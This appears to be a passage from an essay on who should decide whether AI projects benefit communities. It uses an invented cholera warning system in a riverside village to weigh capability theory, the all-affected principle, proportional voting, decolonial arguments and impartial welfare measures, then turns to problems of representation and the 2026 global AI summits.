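These beliefs need different arguments, which justify different amounts of power. The smallest amount is a voice, which obliges the people in charge to listen and reply. A veto lets a community stop a project but not choose another. A community with full control also sets the aim, picks the tool and spends the money.

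An invented case helps to separate them. A riverside village of 2,000 people has a cholera outbreak in most rainy seasons. A foundation offers a warning system that would use well sensors, clinic records and mobile-phone data to predict outbreaks ten days ahead. Independent doctors expect it to prevent three deaths a year, mostly among small children. The villagers hold several meetings, hear the doctors out and vote against it by a clear majority.

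Many of them remember the last time officials declared an outbreak, when police closed the market for six weeks and buyers stayed away for months. Others don't want records of who is ill to leave the village. A few say that cholera comes with the rains and people have always lived with it.

### Does a community's judgement make a system beneficial?

One defence of this idea starts from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. It judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by their income or satisfaction. A "functioning" is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, and a "capability" is the real opportunity to achieve it. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) gives the example of Gandhi, who was as undernourished during a fast as a famine victim but, unlike the victim, could have eaten.

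On this approach, the warning system benefits the villagers if it gives them a better chance of avoiding cholera, even if some ignore the warnings. But it may also reduce their ability to earn a living or keep an illness private, so someone has to decide which capabilities count.

Nussbaum supplies a list. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, names ten central capabilities:

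1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, including safety from violence
4. use of the senses, imagination and thought
5. emotional attachment
6. practical reason, or planning one's own life
7. affiliation with others, on terms of equal dignity
8. concern for other species
9. play
10. control over one's political and material environment

A society is not fully just unless it secures at least a minimum level of all ten capabilities for every citizen, and extra wealth or more of one capability cannot make up for a lack of another. Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice needs such a list because freedoms conflict. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air, and praising freedom in general doesn't help anyone choose between them. People's preferences are not a reliable guide either. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without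 a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but only the vote is a basic entitlement.

Sen has often named capabilities that matter, but he refuses to fix a final list. Different purposes call for different lists, and conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to focus on elementary education and basic health, but access to the internet later became important too. Through public debate, people also discover freedoms they had overlooked, such as freedom from fixed family roles. The relative importance of capabilities also changes, since food should take priority over shelter when people are starving, but perhaps not when they are well fed and homeless. Sen objects to a list "chosen by theorists without any general social discussion or public reasoning".

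Sen and Nussbaum are closer than this suggests. Nussbaum's list is open to revision, and she keeps its items abstract so that each country can work out the details. She also thinks a list can be right for every country without entitling outsiders to impose it. Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every list.

Sen requires public reasoning to be open and informed, and to include views from "a certain distance", because people who hear only their neighbours may never notice a prejudice they share. He therefore does not treat a local vote as final. If a village voted on an AI system, Sen would want to know whether everyone could speak freely and whether they had heard from places that already use such a system. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that even this procedure assumes some values in advance, since it treats deliberation as valuable before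 anyone has deliberated about whether it is.

*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to AI and sides with Sen, arguing that the people who live with a system must determine whether it does social good. In its framework, PACT, researchers first identify every group the project would affect. They bring in at least one member of each if they can, and compensate these partners for their time. Before anyone chooses a technology, the partners discuss what people want to be able to do or be, and what the most vulnerable among them want first. They also look for "fertile" capabilities, which lead to others. Being able to read, for example, can help a person find work.

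The community later judges the system by its effect on those capabilities rather than by its accuracy alone. The community's representatives can also end the project. For example, the project may have to end if designers want to stop elephant poaching but the community thinks hunting elephants is acceptable.

Bondi and colleagues prefer deliberation to majority rule, because most of a community might vote for a polluting factory while the few who live beside the site object. Deliberation should look for decisions everyone can reasonably accept. They also say that nobody may lose basic entitlements for the sake of overall welfare, and this protection holds whether or not the community votes for it. So they think a project must respond to the community's values to be good, but not that the community's approval is enough to make it good.

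Other writers on AI put less weight on the community's verdict. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) follows Nussbaum and argues that nobody can remove a central capability from the list without violating human dignity. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) assesses a system by whether it helps individuals advance their own life plans. By that test, the warning system might benefit families near the river but harm market traders, so there would be no single verdict for the village.

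The village case counts against the idea that a system benefits people just because they judge that it does. If that were true, the villagers who argued at the meetings about whether the system would help them would have had no fact to disagree about. They also couldn't say they had been wrong if they changed their minds after a bad outbreak. And a child who dies of cholera after the village has turned down a warning has lost something even if the adults voted to turn it down.

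A narrower and more convincing claim is that the village should have authority over the success measure but only a voice on factual questions, such as how many deaths the system would prevent. Measurement cannot determine how the villagers should weigh three deaths against six weeks without income and a loss of privacy. Sen thinks theory cannot fix such weights in advance either, which is a good reason to leave them to the village. Nussbaum would limit the village's authority further, because she considers a child's chance of growing up a basic entitlement that other people's income cannot outweigh.

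### Do the people affected know best?

Outsiders often miss what residents know. In *Rural Development* (1983), Robert Chambers, a British scholar of rural poverty, described how visiting experts get a misleading picture of poor places. They keep to the good roads, talk mostly to better-off men and come in the dry season, when travel is easy. But hunger and disease are often worst during the rains. An engineer who visited a village in the dry season might put sensors in wells that nobody drinks from once the river rises.

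The political scientist James C. Scott found a similar problem in large government schemes. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easier to count and harvest. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly, because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge that people gain from long experience of a place and that planners tend to leave out.

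Experts may also hear this knowledge and dismiss it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. If a fish seller with no schooling says the system won't work, a visiting statistician may attribute the objection to fear of technology.

But she could be right, because the doctors' estimate of three deaths assumes that sick people go to the clinic. If the villagers expect a warning to close the market, some will hide their illness, and the system will lose the data it needs. The traders know this because they would hide their own illness.

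#### What experience cannot show

The traders can't learn from experience how many deaths the system would prevent. Outbreaks vary from year to year, and a village could, by luck, go three years without a death. PATH estimates that a trial of AI Consult would need about 139,000 people, which gives some idea of how hard small effects are to detect. The doctors' evidence on this question is much better than anyone's memory.

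In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that such expertise still gives nobody a right to extra votes. A doctor may know which method will achieve an aim without understanding other people's interests or wanting to advance them. Experts should gain influence by persuading the people who decide. The doctors in the village had the chance to do this and failed, perhaps because the villagers misunderstood the numbers or cared about other things as well.

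#### Preferences shaped by hardship

A more troubling objection is that what people have been through can make them poor judges of their own good. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" and explained it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster considers such preferences irrational because an unconscious process produces them.

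Nussbaum and Sen worry that people who grow up with second-class status, especially women, may come to accept it. A planner who only asks people what they want will then tend to preserve the injustice. The poor mothers in Arnstein's examples asked for playgrounds, having never heard that health insurance was possible. The villagers who say that people have always lived with cholera may likewise have stopped expecting clean water because no government ever supplied it.

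But officials can easily abuse this objection by dismissing almost any refusal by a poor person as adaptive. The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to keep the idea of adaptive preferences while preventing this abuse. Khader (2009) argues that treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy leads people to identify the wrong preferences as adaptive and gives public institutions poor guidance.

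*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives Khader's three-part definition of an adaptive preference. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and the foundation could make all of them in the village:

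- It could mistake a choice between bad options for a real preference. The villagers rejected warnings that came with market closures, and they might accept warnings that came with compensation.
- It could overlook a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her income and physical safety. The traders are likewise protecting one part of a decent life at the expense of another.
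- It could confuse an unfamiliar way of life with deprivation. A family that wants to nurse its sick at home may value being together, and may understand perfectly well what a hospital offers.

After ruling these out, the foundation would have good reason to suspect only the villagers who accept cholera as normal. Khader proposes deliberating with them. Outsiders should bring only a vague, minimal idea of what living well means, and work out the details with the people concerned. The conversation may change the outsiders' minds too.

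The reviewer supports much of this but has two objections. First, if the woman's choice is reasonable given her options, the fault lies in the options, and it isn't clear why anyone should call her preference adaptive. Second, even if it would be disrespectful to tell people that their preferences are not autonomous, that does not show the preferences are autonomous. Khader admits that a few people may still not want to flourish after deliberating, and these are the hard cases for the theory.

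These arguments support giving the village a strong voice from the start of the project. The foundation should usually defer to residents on how the system would work in daily life, and residents should take the doctors' figures seriously. But if residents have heard all the evidence and are still mistaken, a veto would have to be justified by their right to decide rather than by superior knowledge.

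### A right to be wrong

Sen gives an example of such a right. A woman called Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay at home, they take away an opportunity. But if they order her to go out, they also wrong her, even though she does what she wanted. Sen concludes that capabilities can't capture everything that matters about freedom, because people also have a claim to fair processes. By the same reasoning, a foundation that put sensors in the wells overnight would wrong the villagers even if they would have voted for the sensors.

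How Natasha spends her evening mainly affects her, but cholera spreads, so decisions about it affect many people. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces this idea to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Under the principle, the villagers should be able to influence a foreign foundation's decisions that affect them, even though they can't vote in the foundation's country.

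Taken literally, the all-affected principle includes far too many people. The political scientist Robert Dahl recalled a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections, since the results affect them so much. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that any version has to specify whether it covers people who are actually, probably or only possibly affected by a decision.

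In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin accepted the widest version of the all-affected principle, under which everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent version, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups of voters.

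#### Power in proportion to stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead give people power in proportion to their stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. People with no stake would get no power, and feeling strongly about an issue would not by itself give anyone more. They argue that this shows people more respect than equal votes do when stakes are very unequal, because equal votes would let a barely affected majority impose a heavy loss on a minority.

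They also prove a theorem about voting. Let Iᵢ(x) stand for how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between options x and y, the weight of each person's vote is:

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everybody votes for their own interests, the option with more weighted votes also has the higher total of f(Iᵢ). The votes for an option add up to the gains it would bring, and the votes against it add up to the losses, so it wins only if the gains are larger.

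Suppose the village has 1,000 adults, and a town downstream, which catches some of the village's outbreaks, has 10,000. The effects in this invented example already include the adjustment f:

| Group | Adults | Effect of the system on each | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers who depend on the market | 700 | Loss of 2 | 1,400 against |
| Villagers who live beside the river | 300 | Gain of 3 | 900 for |
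| People in the town downstream | 10,000 | Gain of 0.1 | 1,000 for |

If only the village votes, it rejects the system by 700 to 300 with equal votes, and by 1,400 to 900 with weighted votes. If the town votes too, the system wins the weighted vote by 1,900 to 1,400, because each townsperson cares far less but there are many more of them.

The table leaves out the children, who have the most at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent their interests. On the main political questions, they would spread that responsibility across all voters rather than give parents extra votes. On this view, a trader should vote partly on behalf of other people's children. If enough traders did, the village itself might accept the system.

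Somebody also has to decide whether a trader loses 2 units or 4. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie the measurement of interests to a theory of social justice, so their method needs a standard of benefit before anyone votes. The village and the foundation disagree about that standard. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that people can often judge roughly how large a stake is without knowing which way someone will vote. The warning system, for example, clearly matters more to the villagers than to the foundation's staff abroad.

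Proportional power therefore gives the village a large share of the decision but no automatic veto. The village's share grows as the effects on outsiders shrink. If the foundation were offering a crop-advice chatbot that affected only the village's farmers, they would have almost full control.

Fung and Gray summarise a further objection from the political theorist Anna Stilz. A self-governing group shares values and priorities, and it can lose control of its decisions if affected outsiders get a vote. Minorities such as the Navajo in the United States may be outvoted in a larger body. For the village, the all-affected principle could mean replacing one outside authority, the foundation, with another, the town.

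#### When the decision-maker is a donor

The principle applies especially strongly to philanthropists, because the people they help usually can't vote them out. Fung and Gray report Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich's argument about the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana. About $100 million supported treatment and care, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. But infant deaths rose, and the number of women dying in pregnancy or childbirth jumped. Some critics blame the programme for offering much higher pay, which drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care.

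The case shows that a health project affects people besides its intended beneficiaries, including a pregnant woman whose nurse has left for a better-paid job. Fung and Gray do not give evidence that giving patients more say would have prevented this, and patients with HIV might well have voted for the programme.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich think donors should share power even when they do no harm, because a donor who decides alone what is good for other adults treats them as less than equals. Jennifer Rubenstein also considers the reverse of the principle, that people unaffected by a decision should have no influence over it. Taken strictly, this would leave a foundation's staff with very little say over the village's wells, and Rubenstein suggests that some international aid organisations should not exist in their present form. A donor could reply that paying for something gives the donor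 a legitimate say in it. That is a fair reason to let the foundation decide whether to fund the system, but a much weaker reason to let it override the village.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only as long as the master allows it. For Pettit, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning the power to interfere in their choices at will, without having to respect their interests. In 2024, Jonne Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés applied this idea to participation in AI.

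Even if the foundation meant well and its system worked well, it would still have power over the village. It could start selling the data, change what triggers a warning or switch everything off after the villagers had come to rely on it. They would have to hope that it stayed generous. In the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, Sean Gray argues that people's influence should track relationships of power like this one, and not only particular decisions.

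On this view, the villagers need a way to check the foundation. A contract they could enforce in court, a right to stop the system and a fair way to challenge decisions about it might together be enough. This supports giving the villagers a veto over what the foundation does in the village, but it doesn't require them to run the system or control the foundation's budget.

The argument is weaker against a public authority. If a health ministry ordered sensors for the wells under a law that villagers could contest in court and at elections, its power would not be arbitrary in Pettit's sense, as long as those checks worked for poor villagers as well as for people in the capital. The traders could also dominate others. If a riverside family loses a child because it is always outvoted in favour of the market, it has little reason to feel free just because the voters were its neighbours.

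### The decolonial argument

Unlike the arguments so far, the decolonial argument depends on a community's history of foreign rule. Mohamed, whose criticism of AI for good also drew on colonial history, made this argument with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac in *Decolonial AI* (2020). According to Bondi and colleagues, the three want people to build AI specifically to dismantle colonial forms of oppression. One of those forms is dispossession, in which outsiders design for a community without giving it a say. *Decolonial AI* proposes critical scrutiny of technical work, design in which both sides learn from each other, and a move from benevolence to solidarity.

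Benevolence leaves the giver in charge, but if the foundation acted in solidarity, it would first ask what the villagers were already trying to achieve and whether it could help. They might be campaigning for piped water, which would do more against cholera than a warning. In *Interfacing Artificial Intelligence for Social Good (AI4SG) and Relational AI Ethics*, Arora and Sarkar report a related criticism from the media scholar Mirca Madianou, who connects humanitarian chatbots with the "colonial legacies of humanitarianism".

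Suppose colonial officials once burned houses in this village to stop an epidemic. The villagers would then have good reason to distrust a foreign health programme. They could also say that outsiders had taken authority over their health from them, and that a seat on the foundation's advisory board would return only a small part of it. This argument supports more community power than any of the others, since it favours full control, including the choice of aim and whether to use AI at all.

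But it is mainly an argument against outsiders. It shows why a foreign foundation shouldn't overrule the village, but not whether the national government may, or whether the traders may overrule the families by the river. It can also make local critics look like agents of foreigners. A mother in the village who wants the warning system is still a villager, even though she agrees with the foundation. Sen points out that supposedly foreign criticisms often match those of dissenters within a society, and that calling imprisoned Iranian dissidents "ambassadors of Western values" would add insult to injury.

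### The case for measuring welfare impartially

The strongest rival to community authority is the view that who decides matters much less than how much suffering the decision prevents. On this view, a funder should measure people's welfare as carefully as it can, count everyone equally and spend its money where it does the most good. If the warning system costs $60,000 a year and prevents three deaths, and mosquito nets elsewhere would prevent 12 for the same price, the funder should buy the nets. The village's opinion of the system matters only as evidence of how well it would work.

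The impartial view includes people whom the other arguments can leave out. The children who would have gained those extra years of life from the nets live in places where the foundation has no project, so nobody invites their parents to a meeting. Giving power to communities with projects can favour them over communities that no funder has noticed. The impartial view also gives weight to the lives of the village's own children. Most of the three people who will probably die each year for lack of a warning are small children, and an adult's right to decide does little to help them.

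Bondi and colleagues object that a measure of total welfare can hide who gains and who loses. They compare a policy that maximises total welfare with a machine-learning model trained mostly on one kind of example, which tends to do well on that kind and badly on the rest. However, an impartial funder can largely meet this objection by giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as the function f does in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem.

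Rights are harder to explain by outcomes alone. Sen notes that women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, so someone who cared only about equalising the chance of a long life could argue for giving women less medical attention than men with the same illness. Most people would reject this as unfair, even if it made lifespans more equal. So outcomes are not all that matters, though this doesn't show that a right to fair treatment outweighs any number of deaths.

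A funder can be impartial between people and still impose its own idea of what is good for them, because even impartial measurement needs weights that somebody has to choose. GiveWell, for example, counts a stranger's child in Kenya as much as any other child, but when it revised how it weighs age groups against each other, its donors' views counted for 60 percent of the result.

The conflict with community power is smaller if the community has a veto rather than full control. Suppose the village refuses the system and the foundation takes the $60,000 to a second village, which wants it and where it would prevent two deaths a year. The refusal then leads to one additional death a year overall, not three. If the best alternative is the nets, the refusal saves lives. But if the village controlled the money and spent it on a roof for the market, all three deaths would have to be weighed against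 the roof's benefits. An impartial funder can therefore often respect a veto while giving up little of the good it could do, but it could give up far more by handing over its budget.

That reasoning does not work for a health ministry, which is responsible for both this village and the town downstream and can't choose to work elsewhere. But before overruling anyone, it could change the offer. Most opponents feared another six weeks without income, so a guarantee to pay the traders whenever a warning closed the market might win the vote.

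## Who speaks for a community?

The riverside village rejected the cholera warning system by 700 votes to 300. Suppose another 500 people come every rainy season to work in the fields, and sleep in huts by the river, where the disease is worst. If they had all voted for the system, it would have won by 800 to 700. The villagers can't use a vote to settle whether these workers belong, because they would first have to decide who may take part in it. The all-affected principle would include the workers, while a rule based on land or descent would exclude them.

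Real groups face the same problem. Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez challenged the rule, which excluded her children. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear the case, largely to protect the tribe's right to govern itself. A project that promised to do whatever the tribe's members decided would have had to leave out the Martinez children.

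Even a group with a settled membership needs someone to speak for it when its members can't all attend, and a way to make decisions when they disagree.

### A majority for every aim

Suppose a cooperative of 300 farmers is paying for a chatbot and can afford to do one thing really well. It could keep members' questions private, answer in the local language, or answer quickly on a weak phone signal. The members fall into three equal groups:

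| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women who want to ask about health as well as crops | Privacy | Local language | Speed |
| 100 older farmers who speak only the local language | Local language | Speed | Privacy |
| 100 farmers who trade at the market | Speed | Privacy | Local language |

The women and the traders prefer privacy to local language, so privacy wins by 200 to 100. The women and the older farmers prefer local language to speed, so local language wins by 200 to 100. But the traders and the older farmers prefer speed to privacy, so speed wins by 200 to 100. Whichever aim the cooperative adopts, there is another that two-thirds of its members prefer.

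The voting rule then determines the winner. If the chair first puts privacy against local language, privacy wins that vote but loses the final one to speed. If the chair starts with local language against speed, privacy is the final winner, and if the chair starts with speed against privacy, local language is. The aim the chair holds back for the final vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the result without breaking any rule.

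Other voting rules give different results. If each member votes once for a favourite, the three aims tie at 100 votes each. They also tie, at 300 points each, if a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. But if ten more women join and rank the aims as the other women do, privacy wins the vote for favourites with 110 votes, even though 200 of the 310 members prefer speed to privacy.

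In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority preferences can form a circle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can guarantee a consistent order while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single person dictates the result.

Voting can still be useful, because circles arise only from a particular pattern of disagreement. They can't arise if everyone places the options on the same scale, such as cheap to expensive, and prefers whichever is nearer their favourite. Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues found in 2013 that people's rankings tended to move closer to this single-scale pattern after organised discussion. The farmers might also bargain, for example by giving up some speed on health questions in return for more privacy.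 But a funder who reports that "the community wants privacy" may only be reporting a result of the order in which the votes were held. Members would be safer agreeing on the rule before anyone knows which aim it favours.

### Speaking for people who are absent

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners take them. She also argued that when privileged people speak for a less privileged group, they often reinforce the group's subordination, even if they mean well. For example, Alcoff discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of Native women's lives. Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because such books were making it harder for their own work to be heard.

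Alcoff accepts that people may sometimes speak for others. Doctors who keep quiet about a dangerous chatbot because they think patients should speak for themselves may leave those patients with the chatbot. Alcoff asks people who want to speak for others to examine their motives, how their position influences what they say, and what effect their words will have, and to stay accountable for those words. An NGO could therefore testify about a chatbot in parliament, as long as patients can find out what it said and correct it.

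The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak was less hopeful. *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) is about people so cut off from power that nobody takes in what they say. One of its examples is sati, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. British officials presented their ban as rescuing the women, while Indian defenders of the practice claimed that the widows wanted to die. Both sides spoke for the widows, and the records preserve almost nothing of what the widows thought. In Salta, too, the ministry and its feminist critics spoke for girls whose views are missing from the published accounts.

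Benita Parry, another literary critic, objected that women in colonial India did make themselves heard, for instance as healers and singers, and that Spivak had not listened for them. If Parry is right, the problem is partly how people listen, and a project can correct some of that. Its staff can interview women in their own language, away from their husbands, and read the report back to them before anyone else sees it, though the staff still choose which answers go into the report.

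### Whoever is in the room

People who study aid call it "elite capture" when a group's better-placed members take over a collective process or its benefits. For example, a village headman might put his cousins on the list for free fertiliser.

In a 2020 essay and in *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes meetings where people try to make up for past exclusion by deferring to whoever present belongs to a marginalised group. But a person usually needs an education, a job and perhaps a visa to attend these meetings. A Kenyan engineer at a conference in Geneva may know a lot about AI in Kenya but no more than the Swiss delegates do about life in a Kenyan refugee camp. If the others defer to the engineer, they may feel they have heard from the refugees.

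Táíwò would rather people built institutions that work for those who are absent from the discussion. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about their tap water. The residents needed scientists to test the water, which deference at a meeting would not have given them.

Better-off members can still represent a group faithfully. They often have the time and schooling to read a contract, and village leaders in the Indonesian experiment did not steer money to their friends. Taking the decision away from a local elite usually means giving it to a richer and more distant one. The danger of capture is a good reason for secret ballots, published accounts and term limits, but not for handing the decision back to a foundation.

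### Women inside the group

Capture can also follow lines of sex, age or caste. Political theorists call the people who lose out "minorities within minorities", although women are often half the group. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), by the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, argues that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women, because the people who negotiate those rights are mostly older men. During the 1980s, for example, the French government quietly let immigrant men bring several wives into the country. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women said polygamy was barely tolerable in their home countries and unbearable in France.

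An AI project could easily repeat this. A council of male elders might ask for a health chatbot that refuses to discuss contraception, and the funder might agree out of respect for local culture.

Critics, some of them writing in the same book, replied that Okin judged other cultures from outside and underrated the women who were already changing them. Outsiders have used women's rights as an excuse to take over, as in the colonial debate about sati. But Okin's main practical demand was only that women, especially younger women, be properly represented when a group negotiates its rights. A funder can insist on that without deciding what the women should say.

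### Six possible representatives

No representative avoids all these problems, but it is possible to check how each one got the job and how it could lose it.

| Representative | Who authorised it? | Who can remove it? | Whom does it tend to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Voters, where elections are fair | Voters, at the next election | Small minorities, non-citizens and peoples who claim authority of their own |
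| NGO | Its founders, board and donors | The board, or donors who stop paying | People it doesn't work with, or who disagree with it |
| Customary leader | Custom, descent or a council of elders | Elders in some places, nobody in others | Often women, young people and newcomers |
| Elected cooperative | Its members | Its members | Non-members, such as labourers without land |
| Randomly chosen assembly | Whoever organises the lottery | Usually nobody, but it dissolves after its task | People who can't attend and, by chance, small groups |
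| Users | Nobody, since they speak for themselves | Nobody, though each can stop using the tool | People without phones, and people the tool affects but who don't use it |

NGOs often know a community well, but they can blur the difference between themselves and the people they serve. CARE International's *AI and the Global South* presents research, done with the consulting company Accenture, that "amplifies Global South voices from 12 countries". These voices come mainly from civil society organisations, with some from technology companies and aid agencies.

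Leaders are easier to remove in a cooperative with an elected board, because farmers can vote out a board that signs a bad contract, but labourers on those farms may have no vote.

Choosing members by lottery makes it harder for the usual leaders to dominate. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies and citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. But a lottery can leave out a small group entirely. If 20 of a village's 1,000 adults are blind, an assembly of 25 adults drawn at random has about a 60 percent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, but then somebody has to decide which groups should get them.

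### Governments as representatives

Unlike the others, a national government can pass laws, fine a company and pay for a service after a donor leaves. Its courts can protect a woman from her own village council. It can also bargain, whereas a village of 2,000 people has little that OpenAI needs. Rwanda's government was at least able to talk to a rival supplier.

Elections are a crude way to control any of this. A farmer who hates the government's chatbot but likes its new road has only one vote to express both opinions. A people that makes up 2 percent of the population can vote in every election without ever changing the result. In some countries, voters can't remove the government.

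The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, showed how governments speak for their people on AI. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the fourth in a series of global summits and the first in the Global South. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) credits India with moving the agenda away from Western priorities. It also reports that the summit recorded 600,000 participants but was criticised for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society.

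Attending the summit did not bring much influence. According to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle*, government bodies helped organise about 40 percent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 percent. Chief executives had their own round table, but labour leaders and marginalised communities had no equivalent. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) calls the engagement of affected communities on rights "woefully absent from the start". A coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not properly taken up grassroots organisations' recommendations, including one for independent oversight, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

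The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", but the only communities it mentions are scientific ones. Its signatories want every country to be able to use AI "for the benefit of their citizens". The signatories included China and Cuba, one-party states where voters cannot replace the ruling party. In a section on "democratizing" AI, they discuss giving countries affordable access to AI resources but don't mention votes for the people affected. They also welcome a voluntary scheme to copy "successful AI use cases" from one region to another, without saying who judges success.

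A short text that nearly 90 countries and organisations can endorse was bound to be vague. Governments can still give communities more power at home, but the text gives them no reason to.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN gives governments a more formal place to speak, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 as a forum for states and "all relevant stakeholders". Under the Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, who choose the main topics and write the summary. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

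Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other kind of stakeholder. A civil society network also gave a keynote during the governments' segment, published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Chima, 2026).

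But those attending were again a selected group. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions judged that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. One of the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, acknowledged a similar problem and partly blamed language barriers, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. At that follow-up event, participants said the people AI affects most had been largely absent, and some described the earlier consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

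The Dialogue can't force anyone to do anything. Its second meeting, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to go further, with the co-chairs seeking "common understandings" on priorities through consultations between governments. They will also take other contributions "into account".

This arrangement treats states as equals, which helps poor countries. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every state is the UN's strength, though it also makes agreement harder. But this equality doesn't extend to communities within states. India's officially recognised tribes have more than 100 million people but no seat at the UN, while Tuvalu has a seat with about 10,000 people. The tribes therefore depend on India's government or an NGO to speak for them.

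Delegates also say different things depending on whom they represent. Uruguay delivered a statement on behalf of China and the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The statement calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and says that states must "remain at the centre". It endorses human oversight and safeguards against discrimination but, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out, does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay's own national statement does refer to AI grounded in human rights law.

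### What Southern civil society asked for

Three days before the Dialogue, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a different account of what the South wants. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* puts their membership at 45 and 26 organisations respectively. The coalitions' *Joint statement* (2026) calls for a "South-led AI paradigm" and argues that Southern communities supply the labour, minerals and water for AI without the power to shape it.

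The full text, republished by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026), makes five main demands. The coalitions want an end to "AI extractivism", more responsibility for the countries that have gained most, and a binding treaty on the conduct of multinational companies. They also want fairer rules on data and a publicly owned international computing facility.

The coalitions' section on data shows how hard it is to speak for both a country and its communities. They want "development sovereignty" to be a core principle for data that crosses borders, and they want communities to have rights over how others use and reuse their data. These aims are compatible when a foreign company wants a village's crop records. But if the national government wants the records for its own AI programme and the village refuses, the government can invoke development sovereignty and the village can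 invoke its rights over the data. The coalitions don't specify which should prevail.

The farmers whose records are at stake did not elect the coalitions, and most have probably never heard of them. The statement is therefore better evidence of what 71 organisations want than of what the South wants. That doesn't make its demands wrong. Someone had to object to companies that, by the coalitions' figure, control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity, and few farmers could have gone to Geneva to do it.

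### National control against community control

In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) warns that the term "Global South" hides disagreements within countries as well as between them, which makes it easy to confuse national control with community control. Png also describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include more people without changing who controls the money, sets the agenda and makes the decisions.

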